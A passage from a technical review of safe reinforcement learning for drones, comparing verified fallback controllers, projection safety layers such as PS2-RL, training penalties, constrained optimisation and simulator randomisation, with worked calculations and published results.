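During operation, software derived from the proof determines which actions the proof permits in the current state. It also compares the last movement with the equations to detect when the model is wrong. Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the system reaches during learning is safe as long as the model is accurate.

The method was tested on a simulated car following another car. After 100,000 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning crashed from 10,492 of 12,848 starting states, while the restricted version never crashed. But the restricted version was rarely useful, because from 96% of the starting states it braked too much and lost the car in front. It followed properly from 473 states, which is better than the ordinary version's 72, but both results are poor.

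The algorithm's response to a failure of the second check is more questionable. It lets the policy take any action, including ones the proof had forbidden, on the grounds that a proof about the wrong model no longer justifies the restriction. This is logical, but I would not want it in an aircraft. A gust that pushed the drone towards the fence would make the check fail, and the drone would be free to accelerate when it most needed to brake. Switching to a backup manoeuvre seems better, even without a proof that it will work. An aircraft would also need a model with some tolerance, because exact equations would fail the check almost constantly in real air.

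Fulton and Platzer tried a version that rewards the policy for returning to states where the model holds. At their highest level of disturbance, this reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34.

*Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes a formally verified fallback controller that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built to take over from the main controller and prevent a collision. The team then recognised that the two controllers could interfere with each other and stop the aircraft from reaching its goal. This led to a project called Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning, which tries to prove that the trained network itself is safe.

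The proof uses a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of conditions or shows that none exist. An engineer can use it to search for a state in which the network's command would lead to a collision. If none exists, the network needs no fallback for that hazard, at least in the model. The team demonstrated this on a small network that avoids other aircraft. Unlike the list of permitted actions, this approach depends on how well training went. A badly trained network fails the check, and any retrained network must be checked again.

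### Projecting commands onto the permitted set

Most flight policies output continuous commands, such as a thrust and three rotation rates, and limiting them to a short list of actions would make them clumsy. A projection layer avoids this by replacing each proposed command with the nearest permitted one at the final stage of the network. In flight, this is the same calculation as a barrier filter's minimal correction, but here it is differentiable, so the training algorithm can work out how a small change in the network's weights would change the corrected command.

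Suppose the drone is 30 metres from the fence and the limit requires it to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. The network proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² towards the fence and 2 m/s² sideways. The layer changes the forward acceleration to −2.5 m/s² and leaves the sideways acceleration alone. A slight change to the network's forward command would not affect the output, but a change to its sideways command would, so training can concentrate on the sideways command.

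*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL. It combines such a layer with the backup method, in which a better recovery manoeuvre means a larger admissible set. Yun and colleagues train a separate network to perform this manoeuvre instead of designing it by hand.

The recovery has to end in a base set, a small region around steady flight that a simple linear controller can hold indefinitely. In the main example, a quadrotor has to stay below a ceiling of 3 metres. The base set surrounds a hover at 2 metres and reaches no higher than 2.49 metres. Yun and colleagues prove that such a set exists for any system that linear control can stabilise near an equilibrium, provided the set is small enough. For a particular aircraft, an assurer would have to check that the set lies within the limits, that the controller never commands more than the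 motors can deliver, and that the full non-linear motion stays inside the set.

Next, they train the recovery policy. It earns a reward only when it first reaches the base set. The reward is βᴺ, where N is the number of steps taken and β is slightly below 1. With β = 0.99 and 50 steps a second, the policy earns 0.61 for arriving after one second and 0.37 for arriving after two. It earns no reward if it hits the ceiling first. The policy thus learns to recover safely and, where it can, quickly.

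The recovery policy needs no certification, because the software simulates it at every step. A poor policy makes the admissible set smaller but no less safe. If the inspection drone's recovery policy had learned to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared instead of 5, the drone would need 45 metres instead of 22.5 to stop from 15 metres per second. The layer would slow the drone down much earlier, which would be inconvenient but harmless.

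Training produced a good recovery policy for the quadrotor. It reached the base set within two seconds from 84% of the test states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed controller. From states just below the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. In a simpler problem with three state variables, the largest admissible set can be calculated on a grid. A recovery policy with three seconds to act covered 98% of that set at the one speed examined.

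Finally, Yun and colleagues freeze the recovery policy and train the main policy through the projection layer. At each step, the layer simulates two seconds of recovery and calculates how changing the present command would affect every point on that path. This gives 101 conditions for the ceiling, one for reaching the base set and eight for the limits of the four commands. The layer then finds the nearest command that meets all 110. Each decision takes 0.62 milliseconds, but on a data-centre graphics card that a small drone could not carry.

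### The PS2-RL theorem and its assumptions

The theorem states that, for any main policy whatsoever, the aircraft stays within its limits at every sampled moment and never receives a command beyond its actuators' limits. The proof has four steps:

- From any state in the admissible set, the recovery policy's own command meets all the conditions, so the layer always has at least one command to choose.
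- The layer only outputs commands that meet the conditions.
- Any such command keeps the aircraft in the admissible set.
- Every state in that set respects the limits.

This argument doesn't depend on the main policy's weights. A separate theorem shows that a network with the layer can still approximate any continuous policy that obeys the conditions, but training might not find the best one.

The theorem requires the aircraft to start in a state from which the recovery works. This is easy to arrange. Yun and colleagues discarded the starting states that failed the test, and a real drone could begin in its base set by hovering.

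The method also requires known, deterministic equations of motion in which the commands enter linearly. This condition is much harder to meet, because wind, delay and an ageing battery all violate it. The paper leaves uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work. A differentiable simulator could replace the equations, but the conditions would then be approximations and the theorem would no longer apply directly. The control rate must also be high enough to keep the aircraft within the limits between samples.

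In the main test, the target path was a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above the ceiling. Yun and colleagues trained ten policies and flew each 1,000 times in simulation. The drone never crossed the ceiling. The learned recovery policy also let the drone follow the loop more closely, with a typical position error of 0.59 metres compared with 1.34 metres for the hand-designed one. The 10,000 flights are a good check on the software, but they are weaker evidence than 10,000 more varied flights would be, because the starting positions differed by only about 0.1 metres from the nominal one.

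Changing a limit means redoing only part of the safety proof. When Yun and colleagues added two walls, they designed a new base set and retrained both policies, and the drone again stayed within its limits in every flight. For safety alone, only the new base set would have needed certification, because the theorem holds for any recovery policy and any main policy.

### Removing the layer

Yun and colleagues also tested what the layer contributes by removing it after training from the policy that had followed the loop best. Safety fell from 100% to 0%, with the drone crossing the ceiling in all 1,000 flights. At its highest point, the drone was on average 0.49 metres above the ceiling, almost exactly as far as the target loop rises above it. The network had apparently learned to command the forbidden loop while the layer kept the drone below the ceiling.

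They then took a policy trained without any limits and added the layer only in flight. Safety was again 100%, as the theorem predicts, but the drone followed the loop less accurately. Its errors were about 69–82% higher than with training through the layer, and its position error was roughly 0.9 metres instead of 0.5. The paper describes this as 41–45% worse tracking, but those figures are how much training through the layer reduced the errors.

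Some of this difference may have other causes, because the fully trained policy was the best of ten and had started as a copy of the unlimited policy before receiving further training. Still, the results convincingly support the main conclusion that the layer provides the safety and that training through it improves the flying.

The layer is therefore as critical as any other part of the flight controls. If a fault disables it, the underlying policy may fly the aircraft straight towards the limit. A policy that had also learned to avoid the limit would offer some protection if the layer failed.

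### When adding the layer afterwards works better

*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that training through the layer doesn't always help. In its simulations, a drone flies through narrow mazes using laser range measurements. The drone's policy learned by imitating a conventional controller that plans ahead with a map of the maze.

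A planner covers the route with overlapping ellipsoidal cells, each of which limits both position and velocity. At any moment, the accelerations that keep the drone in its current cell form an ellipse. The layer starts with the acceleration at the centre of this ellipse and moves it towards the policy's proposal in ten steps. Findeisen and colleagues prove that every step ends inside the ellipse, so the layer could stop after any of them and still output a permitted command. Further steps bring the command closer to the permitted acceleration nearest the proposal. The average distance between the two fell from about 1.4 metres per second squared after one step to 0.1 after ten.

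This makes the computing time short and predictable. The policy and layer together took 22 microseconds on a laptop processor, and an earlier version took up about 36 kilobytes of storage on a microcontroller. The problem is simpler than the one PS2-RL solves because there are only two commands and the planner supplies the cells.

The researchers trained policies with and without the layer on three amounts of data, then flew each policy with and without the layer. The table gives the number of flights out of 108 that reached the goal, followed by the number that hit a wall. The rest ran out of time.

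| Training examples | Trained with layer, flown with it | Trained with layer, flown without it | Trained without layer, flown with it | Trained and flown without layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 / 0 | 78 / 6 | 60 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| 20,000 | 90 / 0 | 54 / 0 | 102 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| About 83,000 | 96 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 102 / 0 | 102 / 0 |

Training through the layer clearly helped with the least data, but adding the layer after training gave slightly better results when there was more data, possibly because the expert already obeyed the same ellipse and a policy that imitated it well needed only small corrections. In the PS2-RL test, by contrast, the reward encouraged the policy to cross the ceiling.

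I don't read much into the differences at the larger amounts of data. Each policy flew from six starting states in each maze, and every number in the table is a multiple of six. This suggests that the six flights usually succeeded or failed together, which would make the real sample closer to 18 than 108. If so, the policies trained with the layer did worse in one or two cases out of 18.

Some flights failed because the drone got stuck. In one, a drone using a policy trained without the layer approached a bend, and the layer stopped it. The laser measurements then stayed the same, so the policy kept proposing the same acceleration and the layer kept reducing it to zero. At the same spot, the policy trained with the layer proposed a different sideways acceleration, which left enough permitted forward acceleration for the drone to get round the bend.

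No flight in these tests hit a wall with the layer active. Before any training, every flight without the layer hit a wall, and no flight with it reached the goal. In 1,296 further flights through 72 other mazes, the policy trained on the least data hit a wall 18 times without the layer. Adding the layer prevented all of these contacts but also reduced the number of flights that reached the goal.

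The guarantee covers only the motion the model predicts. When Findeisen and colleagues added a sideways gust, some flights left their cells even though every acceleration was permitted.

### A layer that looks one step ahead

*CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a layer that limits a simulated quadrotor's roll and pitch to 60 degrees. The layer makes the smallest change to the policy's torques that satisfies five conditions. Four keep the predicted tilt at the next step within the limit. The fifth requires a Lyapunov function of the tilt error and rotation speed to keep decreasing, so that the drone settles instead of wobbling. Like PS2-RL's layer, this layer works with existing learning algorithms.

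On the path used in training, the drone never exceeded the tilt limit, and its average sideways error was 6.9 centimetres, compared with 15.7 for a policy trained without the layer. The error barely changed when the researchers switched the layer off after training, a very different result from that of PS2-RL. Following this path well probably doesn't require extreme tilts, so the reward didn't encourage them. However, the published results with the layer off cover only tracking, so they don't show whether the policy still kept the drone within the limit.

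The layer failed when the drone started far from its path. Roll reached 99.9 degrees, even though the calculation had a solution at every step. Cesareo and colleagues suggest including such starts in training, but that would make safety depend on training again. Looking further ahead is more likely to solve the problem. For example, a drone might be tilted at 50 degrees and rotating at 500 degrees per second, with the layer checking it 100 times a second. The next two steps take it to 55 and 60 degrees, both allowed. It must then stop rotating within a hundredth of a second. Some torque would achieve this in theory, but the five conditions don't include the motors' limits, so the motors may be unable to produce it. PS2-RL guards against this by simulating a whole recovery, using only commands within the actuators' limits.

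## Penalising unsafe trajectories in training

Penalties in training leave the policy free to output any command and add no software to the aircraft. They need a simulator that can detect the unsafe event but don't need an admissible set, so they can cover limits that are awkward to write as a barrier function, such as the Have Leash rule about staying out of the lead's jet wash. But nothing enforces the limit once training ends. The aircraft's safety then depends on what the policy learned, which depends on what triggers the penalty, how large it is and whether the episode ends when it applies.

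### What triggers the penalty

The simplest method is to apply a penalty when a violation occurs. In *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026), a drone flying through a simulated forest receives a reward of 100 for reaching its goal, a penalty of 50 for hitting an obstacle and a penalty of 20 for flying much too high or too low. In *CMRL* (2026), the penalty for leaving the permitted region is 10. The effect of a penalty depends on what other rewards the policy can earn, so these figures mean little by themselves.

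A penalty for violations alone does not distinguish a near miss from a flight well clear of the limit, so the best-scoring policy often flies right along the limit. It also gives the policy little to learn from when violations are rare. Many designers therefore add a penalty that grows as the aircraft approaches the limit. The forest drone loses reward as its laser measurements show obstacles getting closer, and a separate quadratic penalty keeps it near a safe range of altitudes.

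However, distance can be a poor measure of danger. The inspection drone is safe hovering 5 metres from the fence, but when it approaches at 15 metres per second from 20 metres away, it can no longer stop in time. A penalty based on distance would punish the hover more. Using the stopping margin, d − v²/(2a), would penalise the fast approach more, since its margin is −2.5 metres, compared with 5 metres in the hover.

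Designers who already have a safety filter can run it in the simulator and penalise the policy when the filter would change its command. *LEARN* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier methods that apply a constant penalty for each intervention and others that make the penalty proportional to the correction. Suppose the filter requires the inspection drone to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. A policy that brakes at 2 needs a correction of 0.5, and one that accelerates at 1 needs a correction of 3.5. A constant penalty is the same in both cases, while a proportional one shrinks as the policy's command gets closer to the safe one.

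### Whether the episode ends

In *CMRL* a collision ends the episode. This is realistic, but it also changes the effective size of the penalty, because it removes all later rewards. If a good hover has a reward of 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, ending the episode removes up to 100 in discounted reward, on top of the stated penalty. If the reward per step is negative instead, ending the episode avoids further negative rewards, which reduces the effective penalty.

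Training can instead penalise every step spent in violation and let the flight continue. A long excursion then receives a larger total penalty than a brief one, and the policy can learn to return to the permitted region. This works well for a fence or ceiling that exists only in software. For a solid obstacle, the simulator has to model what happens after the impact.

Chiu and colleagues let the simulation continue after collisions because they thought the policy would learn from them. When a simulated drone hit an obstacle, it bounced back and spun at a quarter to half a turn per second. When two drones collided, they lost 20% to 80% of their speed and spun at five to ten turns per second. The results depended heavily on these invented numbers. When training used harsher collisions, at least one drone failed to reach its goal in 96% to 98% of test runs, compared with 0% to 24% for the standard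 version.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a shortcut earns 5 more reward than the safe route and causes a crash once in 1,000 times. The expected loss from the crash is 0.001 times the penalty, so the safe route scores higher only if the penalty is above 5/0.001 = 5,000. If the crash comes 200 steps after the decision, discounting reduces its weight further. In general, the penalty P has to satisfy

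P > g/(qγᵏ)

where g is the gain from the shortcut, q is the chance of a crash and k is the number of steps before it happens. With γ = 0.99 and k = 200, γᵏ is 0.134 and the threshold rises to about 37,300. With γ = 0.999 it is only about 6,100, so a discount factor closer to 1 can do much of the work of a larger penalty.

The formula uses the simulator's crash chance, because the policy trains in the simulator. Suppose the real chance is 0.001 but the crash is ten times rarer in the simulator. The shortcut then scores higher in training unless the penalty is above 50,000 (without discounting). A designer who took the chance from accident records might set the penalty at 6,000, which would be ample if the simulator matched the real world but is far too small here. The policy would learn the shortcut and, in real flight, crash once in 1,000 uses. If the simulator can't produce the crash at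 all, no penalty is large enough to prevent the policy from learning the shortcut.

Rare crashes also make learning slow. With a penalty of 6,000 and the correct crash probability, the shortcut is worse than the safe route by 1 on average. But each attempt at the shortcut either gains 5 or loses 5,995, with a standard deviation of about 190. Training would need roughly 140,000 attempts to distinguish a difference of 1 clearly from random variation. This slowness is the best argument for penalising nearness as well, since near misses are much more common than crashes.

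In practice, designers seldom derive penalties this way. *Autonomous UAV Flight Navigation in Confined Spaces* (2025) reports using an automated search tool to choose the weights of its reward terms, which include a crash penalty. This is a sensible way to get a policy to fly through a duct, but a search for good average performance won't necessarily find a penalty large enough to exclude a crash that happens once in 10,000 flights.

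### Rewards that favour crashing or hovering

Suppose a task takes 200 steps, with a penalty of 1 per step to encourage speed and a penalty of 50 for crashing. A policy that completes the task scores −200, while one that crashes immediately scores about −50, so training favours crashing as soon as possible. Discounting with γ = 0.99 doesn't fix this, because the step penalties still total about 87, which is more than the crash penalty. The designer can raise the crash penalty above the total step penalty or add a large bonus for finishing.

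A penalty large enough to rule out the rare dangerous shortcut can also prevent the policy from learning the task. Suppose completing the task earns 100, hovering at the start earns nothing, and crashing incurs a penalty of P. Attempting the task then beats hovering only if the chance of a crash is below 100/(100 + P). That threshold is about 2% with a penalty of 5,000, and 0.27% with the 37,300 calculated above. An untrained policy crashes in nearly every episode, so it will probably learn to hover long before it flies well enough for the task to be worth attempting.

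A smaller penalty avoids this but still allows frequent crashes. The forest drone gains 100 for reaching the goal and loses 50 for a collision. Ignoring the other terms, attempting the flight has a higher expected reward than doing nothing as long as the drone crashes less than two thirds of the time.

*Spiking Neural Network Actor-Critic Proximal Policy Optimization Control for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026) gives a full set of reward and penalty values for a drone that must fly through three windows in order. The drone loses 0.1 per step and 50 for leaving the permitted area. The step penalties would take 500 steps to add up to 50, so crashing early is unattractive. Hovering is a more serious possibility, because the drone also gains up to 0.3 per step for being in line with the centre of the next window and 0.1 for being within its outline. If it hovers exactly in line with the window,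 it gains a net 0.3 per step.

With 300 steps left, hovering until the time limit earns 80, which is 90 minus the timeout penalty of 10. Passing the third window earns 150 plus 200 for finishing, and missing it incurs a penalty of 50. Ignoring discounting and the smaller terms, attempting the window is better than hovering only if the drone has at least about a one-in-three chance of passing through. A well-trained policy would easily exceed that chance, but a poor one might keep hovering and stop improving.

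One remedy is to start with a policy that can already fly, or to raise the penalty gradually. Another is to reduce the reward for progress instead of subtracting a separate penalty. *CORB-Planner* (2025) does this for jerky flight, multiplying the progress reward by a discount, because separate terms are hard to balance. If a step forward earns 5 and the discount is 0.6, the policy still earns 3, so jerky progress never scores worse than standing still. This is suitable for comfort or efficiency, but designers usually want a collision to score worse than standing still.

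### Constrained training

Instead of choosing a penalty, the designer can choose how much unsafe behaviour to allow and let the training algorithm find the penalty. A constrained Markov decision process gives each step a cost c as well as a reward r. The cost might be 1 when the aircraft is outside its limits and 0 otherwise. The aim is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ D

where E is the average over all episodes and D is the budget.

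The Lagrangian method turns this back into ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − μc. The multiplier μ is simply a penalty, and the algorithm adjusts it after each round of training:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(C − D))

Here C is the measured average cost and η is a step size. The penalty rises while C exceeds the policy's budget and falls while C is below it.

In the earlier example, policy A earns 80 and never breaks the altitude floor, while policy B earns 81 and breaks it in one episode out of 200. B's cost is 0.005 if the whole episode counts as one violation. Suppose the budget is 0.001 and η is 10,000. Starting from zero, μ rises by 40 each round while training favours B. Once μ passes 200, training favours A, whose cost is zero, and μ falls by 10 each round until B is ahead again. Training settles into a cycle, with B in use about one round in five. The average cost over the cycle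 is exactly 0.001, as required, but an engineer who stops training while B is in use gets a policy whose cost is five times the budget.

With a budget of zero, μ never falls, so in principle it eventually becomes large enough. But the algorithm raises μ only when it detects violations. If it measures the cost on 100 episodes per round, policy B will show no violations in 61% of rounds.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to respect the budget at every update. It considers only policies that differ slightly from the present one and picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the budget. If none of them meets the budget, the update just reduces the cost. The predictions are approximate, but when the present policy meets the budget, an exact update keeps the next policy's expected cost below

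D + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where δ limits how much the policy may change, and ε is the largest effect, in any state, of the new policy's choice of action on expected future cost. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.001, the cost could exceed the budget by 1.4, which is a very weak assurance when the budget is 0.001.

### Why the budget doesn't limit the worst flight

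Both methods control an average. Suppose the budget allows an average of one violating step per flight, and a fleet makes 1,000 flights. The drone could cross the fence for one step on every flight, a hundredth of a second each time, which might be harmless. Or it could stay inside on 999 flights and spend 1,000 steps outside on the other, long enough to fly 150 metres past the fence at 15 metres per second. Without discounting, the average is the same in both cases.

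A penalty of 1 per violating step is the same however far the aircraft is beyond the limit. With discounting, late violations add little to the total penalty, although they can be just as dangerous to people on the ground.

A budget of exactly zero, by contrast, can only be met if violations never happen, because costs can't be negative. But training estimates the average cost from a limited number of episodes, and it may stop before that average reaches zero.

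### Eight methods compared

Yun and colleagues compared two versions of PS2-RL, the projection-layer method described earlier, with six other methods on two tasks. The first was the quadrotor loop under a 3-metre ceiling. In the second, a simulated vehicle had to follow a curve that swings 2.5 metres to either side of a lane's centre, while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre and keeping its heading within 60 degrees of straight ahead. Both target paths were designed to leave the permitted area, so a policy has to give up some accuracy to stay safe.

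Two of the methods used penalties of 1 and 1,000 for each step in violation. The Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) both had a violation budget of zero. CBF-RL combined a penalty with a barrier-function filter, which it used in training and in flight. Model predictive shielding switched to a learned recovery policy when the aircraft would otherwise enter a state from which it couldn't recover in time. One version of PS2-RL used a hand-designed recovery manoeuvre, and the other used a learned one.

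Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times with different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the random choices in training. They tested each resulting policy on 1,000 simulated episodes. An episode counted as safe only if every state in it was within the limits. In the table, "worst seed" is the safety rate of the least safe policy, and the typical error is the average error of the middle half of the ten policies.

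| Method | Loop: safe episodes | Loop: worst seed | Loop: typical position error (m) | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: worst seed | Lane: typical sideways error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 47.3% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.8% | 0% | 0.53 |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 1.14 | 100% | 100% | 1.11 |
| Lagrangian | 58.6% | 0% | 1.94 | 30.0% | 0% | 0.52 |
| CPO | 70.0% | 0% | 10.62 | 64.2% | 0% | 2.51 |
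| CBF-RL | 100% | 100% | 3.71 | 100% | 100% | 1.75 |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 100% | 1.99 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 0.68 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed recovery | 100% | 100% | 1.34 | 100% | 100% | 0.97 |
| PS2-RL, learned recovery | 100% | 100% | 0.59 | 100% | 100% | 0.53 |

The large penalty did surprisingly well. On the loop, its typical position error was smaller than that of three methods with built-in safety mechanisms. However, the difference from PS2-RL with a hand-designed recovery was within the statistical uncertainty, and that method was better on speed and attitude. The largest violation in 10,000 episodes was 4 millimetres. An engineer could allow for that by training with a ceiling a few centimetres lower, but there is no guarantee that another 10,000 flights would stay within 4 millimetres. On the lane task, the large penalty produced no violations, but its error was twice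 that of PS2-RL with a learned recovery.

Simple arithmetic could have been used to predict that the small penalty would fail. When the curve is 2.5 metres from the lane's centre, a vehicle that stops at the 1.8-metre boundary loses 50 × (0.7/1.8)² = 7.6 reward per step for its sideways error. The penalty for crossing the boundary is 1, which outweighs the error only where the curve is less than about 0.25 metres outside the lane, so crossing was the better choice under the reward the policies were given. This result shows the effect of a badly chosen penalty and is not evidence against penalties in general.

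The Lagrangian method and CPO are more disappointing because they are supposed to remove the need to choose. Their results also varied widely between seeds, which the overall percentages don't show. On the loop, some of the policies trained with the Lagrangian method were safe in nearly every episode, while at least one was never safe. An operator flies one trained policy, not an average of ten, and so needs to know which kind training produced. Testing can show this quite easily when the safety rates are so far apart.

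CPO's 70% probably overstates how safe it was. The loop has a radius of 1.5 metres, so with a typical error of more than 10 metres, the drone was hardly following it. The only limit was a ceiling, so a drone that fell to the ground would count as safe. On the lane task, one of CPO's vehicles ended up 77 metres outside the lane.

The ranking of these methods is uncertain. Yun and colleagues developed PS2-RL and gave the other methods the same training settings wherever those settings applied, which may not have suited all of them. They started the quadrotor penalty baselines from a policy that could already fly the loop, but they mention no such start for the Lagrangian method or CPO. If those two had to learn to fly from nothing, this could explain part of their poor tracking. Still, the results support trying a large fixed penalty before a more complicated constrained method.

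### Penalties from a safety filter

Chiu and colleagues used a filter's corrections to train teams of Crazyflie drones, each 9.2 centimetres across and weighing 47 grams. Each drone uses four small distance sensors, a radio and a processor with 192 kilobytes of memory to avoid obstacles and other drones. Using the filter only in training saves computation in flight. It also lets the filter use the exact positions of all the simulated obstacles, whereas real drones don't have this information about the obstacles around them.

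The barrier function compares the drone's closing speed with the highest speed from which it can still stop. For a stationary obstacle it is

h = √(2ad) − v

where d is the distance to the edge of the safety zone around the obstacle. For the inspection drone at 30 metres and 15 metres per second, h is 17.3 − 15 = 2.3 metres per second. At 20 metres it is −0.9. The function is negative in exactly the same states as the stopping-distance margin, but measures the shortfall as a speed.

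In each simulated step, the reward function compares the policy's four rotor thrusts with those the filter would choose and penalises the difference, weighted by how near the drone is to the boundary. The policy also loses reward for approaching the boundary and for reaching a state in which the filter has no acceptable command. While any of these penalties is active, the reward puts less weight on saving energy, so that the policy doesn't avoid a hard manoeuvre just because it uses a lot of thrust. Separate penalties cover crashing to the floor and flying below 0.2 metres.

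The team added the filter's penalties only late in training, because a filter meant to keep drones apart gives no useful guidance to a policy that can't yet fly. In the harder of two simulated tasks, eight drones had to swap sides among obstacles in 50 test runs. When the penalties were active from the start, 1% of drones hit another drone, compared with 10% when they were added late, and the rate of collisions with obstacles was 4% rather than 8%. But at least one drone failed to reach its goal in 63% of runs, compared with 24%. This looks like a milder form of the hovering problem, although the policy may simply have learned to fly less well.

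Removing the filter's penalties altogether reduced the share of runs in which all eight drones arrived without a collision from 48% to 14%. In both versions the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, had a memory, and most of the gain from the penalties depends on combining them with that kind of critic. Without the memory, the success rate was 34% with the penalties and 30% without them, a difference of two runs out of 50. The penalties probably still help in that case, since they halved collisions between drones, from 11.5% to 5.8%.

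The best policy also ran on the small processors of six real drones, which flew indoors and outdoors with almost no collisions. But in simulation, about one drone in ten collided with another in the harder task, and with 24 drones the share of fully successful runs dropped to 6%. A filter running in flight might have prevented some of these collisions, if the drones' limited sensors could have supplied the positions it needed.

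### A penalised corridor in wind

In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Robust Supervisory Control of UAVs Under Disturbances*, Ahmed, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2023) used a penalty to keep a simulated eight-rotor drone near its route. The learned policy moves the target point that a conventional PID autopilot flies towards, rather than controlling the motors itself. For example, when wind pushes the drone to one side, the policy can move the target to the other.

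In training, each leg of a route takes place inside a 20-metre box around the next waypoint. The drone receives a reward of 400 for reaching the waypoint. Leaving the box or tilting by more than 30 degrees ends the episode with a penalty of 400, and running out of time brings a penalty of 10 per metre still to go. The box moves with the waypoints, so the drone learns from the penalty to stay in a corridor along the route. Ahmed and colleagues call this a "soft-constraint", which is accurate because their algorithm never checks in flight whether the drone is still inside the box.

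The size of the finishing bonus matters because the progress term rewards movement along the route in either direction. It does so because rewarding only movement towards the waypoint gave worse results. A drone that flew back and forth at its top speed of 3 metres per second for the full 20 seconds would earn 60 from this term. Without the bonus of 400 for arriving, the drone might have learned to do this instead.

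In still air, the learned policy performed about as well as the autopilot alone. Under a constant sideways wind force of 5 newtons, nearly a fifth of the drone's available sideways force, it kept flying routes on which the autopilot failed after one or two waypoints. This is good evidence that moving the target point helps in steady wind, but the simulations did not include turbulence.

We can learn much less about the corridor from the results, because Ahmed and colleagues report average rewards and not how often the drone left the box. A leg that ends in an exit has a reward about 800 lower than a successful one. If the drone left the box once in 100 legs, the average would fall by only 8, compared with an average of 463 over the test episodes for the autopilot in still air. Normal variation could easily hide an exit rate that would be unacceptable near buildings. Anyone who trains with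 a penalty should therefore count the violations separately.

### When a penalty does come with a guarantee

Miller and colleagues train a run-time assurance switch with a penalty of r_max/(γⁿ(1 − γ)), which does come with a guarantee about the best-scoring rule, as described earlier. Unlike the parachute switch, their switch can hand control back to the untrusted controller, an extension Lazarus and colleagues had suggested.

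To prove this, suppose the model has n states and no randomness, and the rule's choice depends only on the present state. Within n steps the aircraft must return to a state it has already been in, after which it repeats the same cycle. A rule that ever reaches an unsafe state therefore does so within n steps. The most reward it could collect over an endless flight is r_max/(1 − γ). Discounting leaves more than a fraction γⁿ of the penalty, and the formula already compensates for a reduction by γⁿ, so an unsafe rule always has a negative return. If no step has a negative reward, a safe rule's return is at least zero, so the best rule must be safe.

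The best possible return also shows whether the requirements can be met. If it is negative, no switching rule can keep the aircraft safe, and the designer needs a better fallback or a less demanding limit.

A designer could easily overlook the condition on rewards and copy the formula into a task where it gives no guarantee. The early-crash example, with a reward of −1 per step, is one such task. So are the tracking tasks in the PS2-RL comparison, whose rewards are never positive.

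The number of states is a bigger obstacle. For the two-variable fence problem on a grid of 2,601 cells, with γ = 0.995 and r_max = 1, the formula gives a penalty of about 92 million. With four variables and 6.8 million cells, the penalty has more than 14,000 digits, far too many for a computer's ordinary number formats. Miller and colleagues used the length of an episode instead of the number of states, which keeps the penalty manageable, but the argument then covers only violations that occur before the episode ends. If an episode ends with the inspection drone 10 metres from the fence and flying towards it at 15 metres per second, the drone has broken no limit and receives no penalty, although it can no longer stop in time.

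Randomness makes the formula impractical again. If a gust comes from one of two equally likely directions at each of 400 steps, the least likely path has a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰, and the penalty has to be about 4 × 10¹²³.

In one experiment, a two-dimensional task without obstacles, training failed to find the best rule, and Miller and colleagues had to double the size of the network's layers to get a safe one. They had trained the smaller network with the same formula, so the penalty was not enough by itself.

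The final rules caused no violations in 100 randomised scenarios for each of five tasks. This is useful evidence, but it comes from testing rather than from the theorem. In the task that needed the larger network, the follower came within about a tenth of a second of entering the forbidden zone around its leader. Training rewarded using the untrusted controller but not keeping a distance, so it did not encourage a larger margin. An extra delay of a tenth of a second in the real aircraft could use up that margin.

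## Changing the training environment

Training maximises the average return over everything the simulator produces, so a designer can also change the policy through the simulator, without changing the reward. Adding more wind, actuator failures or starts close to the fence changes both what the policy experiences and which policy scores best. As with penalties, nothing on the aircraft enforces a limit in flight, unless the designer includes the safety filter in the simulator and keeps it on the aircraft.

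### What designers vary

Domain randomisation in *AirDreamer* (2026) varies the drone's mass, inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio. Mass and inertia determine how quickly the drone accelerates and turns for a given thrust and torque, and the thrust-to-weight ratio determines how hard it can climb or brake. Varying one property can sometimes reproduce the effects of varying several. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) describes training under randomised gravity. In stronger gravity the simulated drone sinks unless the policy commands more thrust, as a real drone does when its battery is weak or its mass is higher than expected. The policy therefore learns to adjust its thrust according to the measured velocity.

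For a drone that performs aerobatics, *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies drag by ±50%, the response to commands by ±20% and delay from 4 to 36 milliseconds. At 15 metres per second, a drone travels 6 centimetres during the shortest delay and 54 centimetres during the longest. The quadrotor in *RoVerFly* (2025) trained with loads of up to 200 grams on cables up to a metre long. When it flew below half a metre, a random force that grew stronger closer to the ground imitated the disturbed air there. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) uses a random force to represent whatever the simulator leaves out, so that the policy doesn't come to rely on that simulator's peculiarities.

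Sensor noise needs some care in simulation because a policy with a memory can average out errors that are independent between readings. Averaging 25 readings reduces such an error to a fifth. Real position estimates often drift instead, and averaging does little against drift. *Flying in Clutter on Monocular RGB by Learning in 3D Radiance Fields* (2025) uses more realistic errors in velocity, heading and altitude, which wander and gradually return to zero. It also varies the control delay, so the policy can't adapt to one fixed delay. *AirDreamer*, by contrast, trained its policy with no sensor noise.

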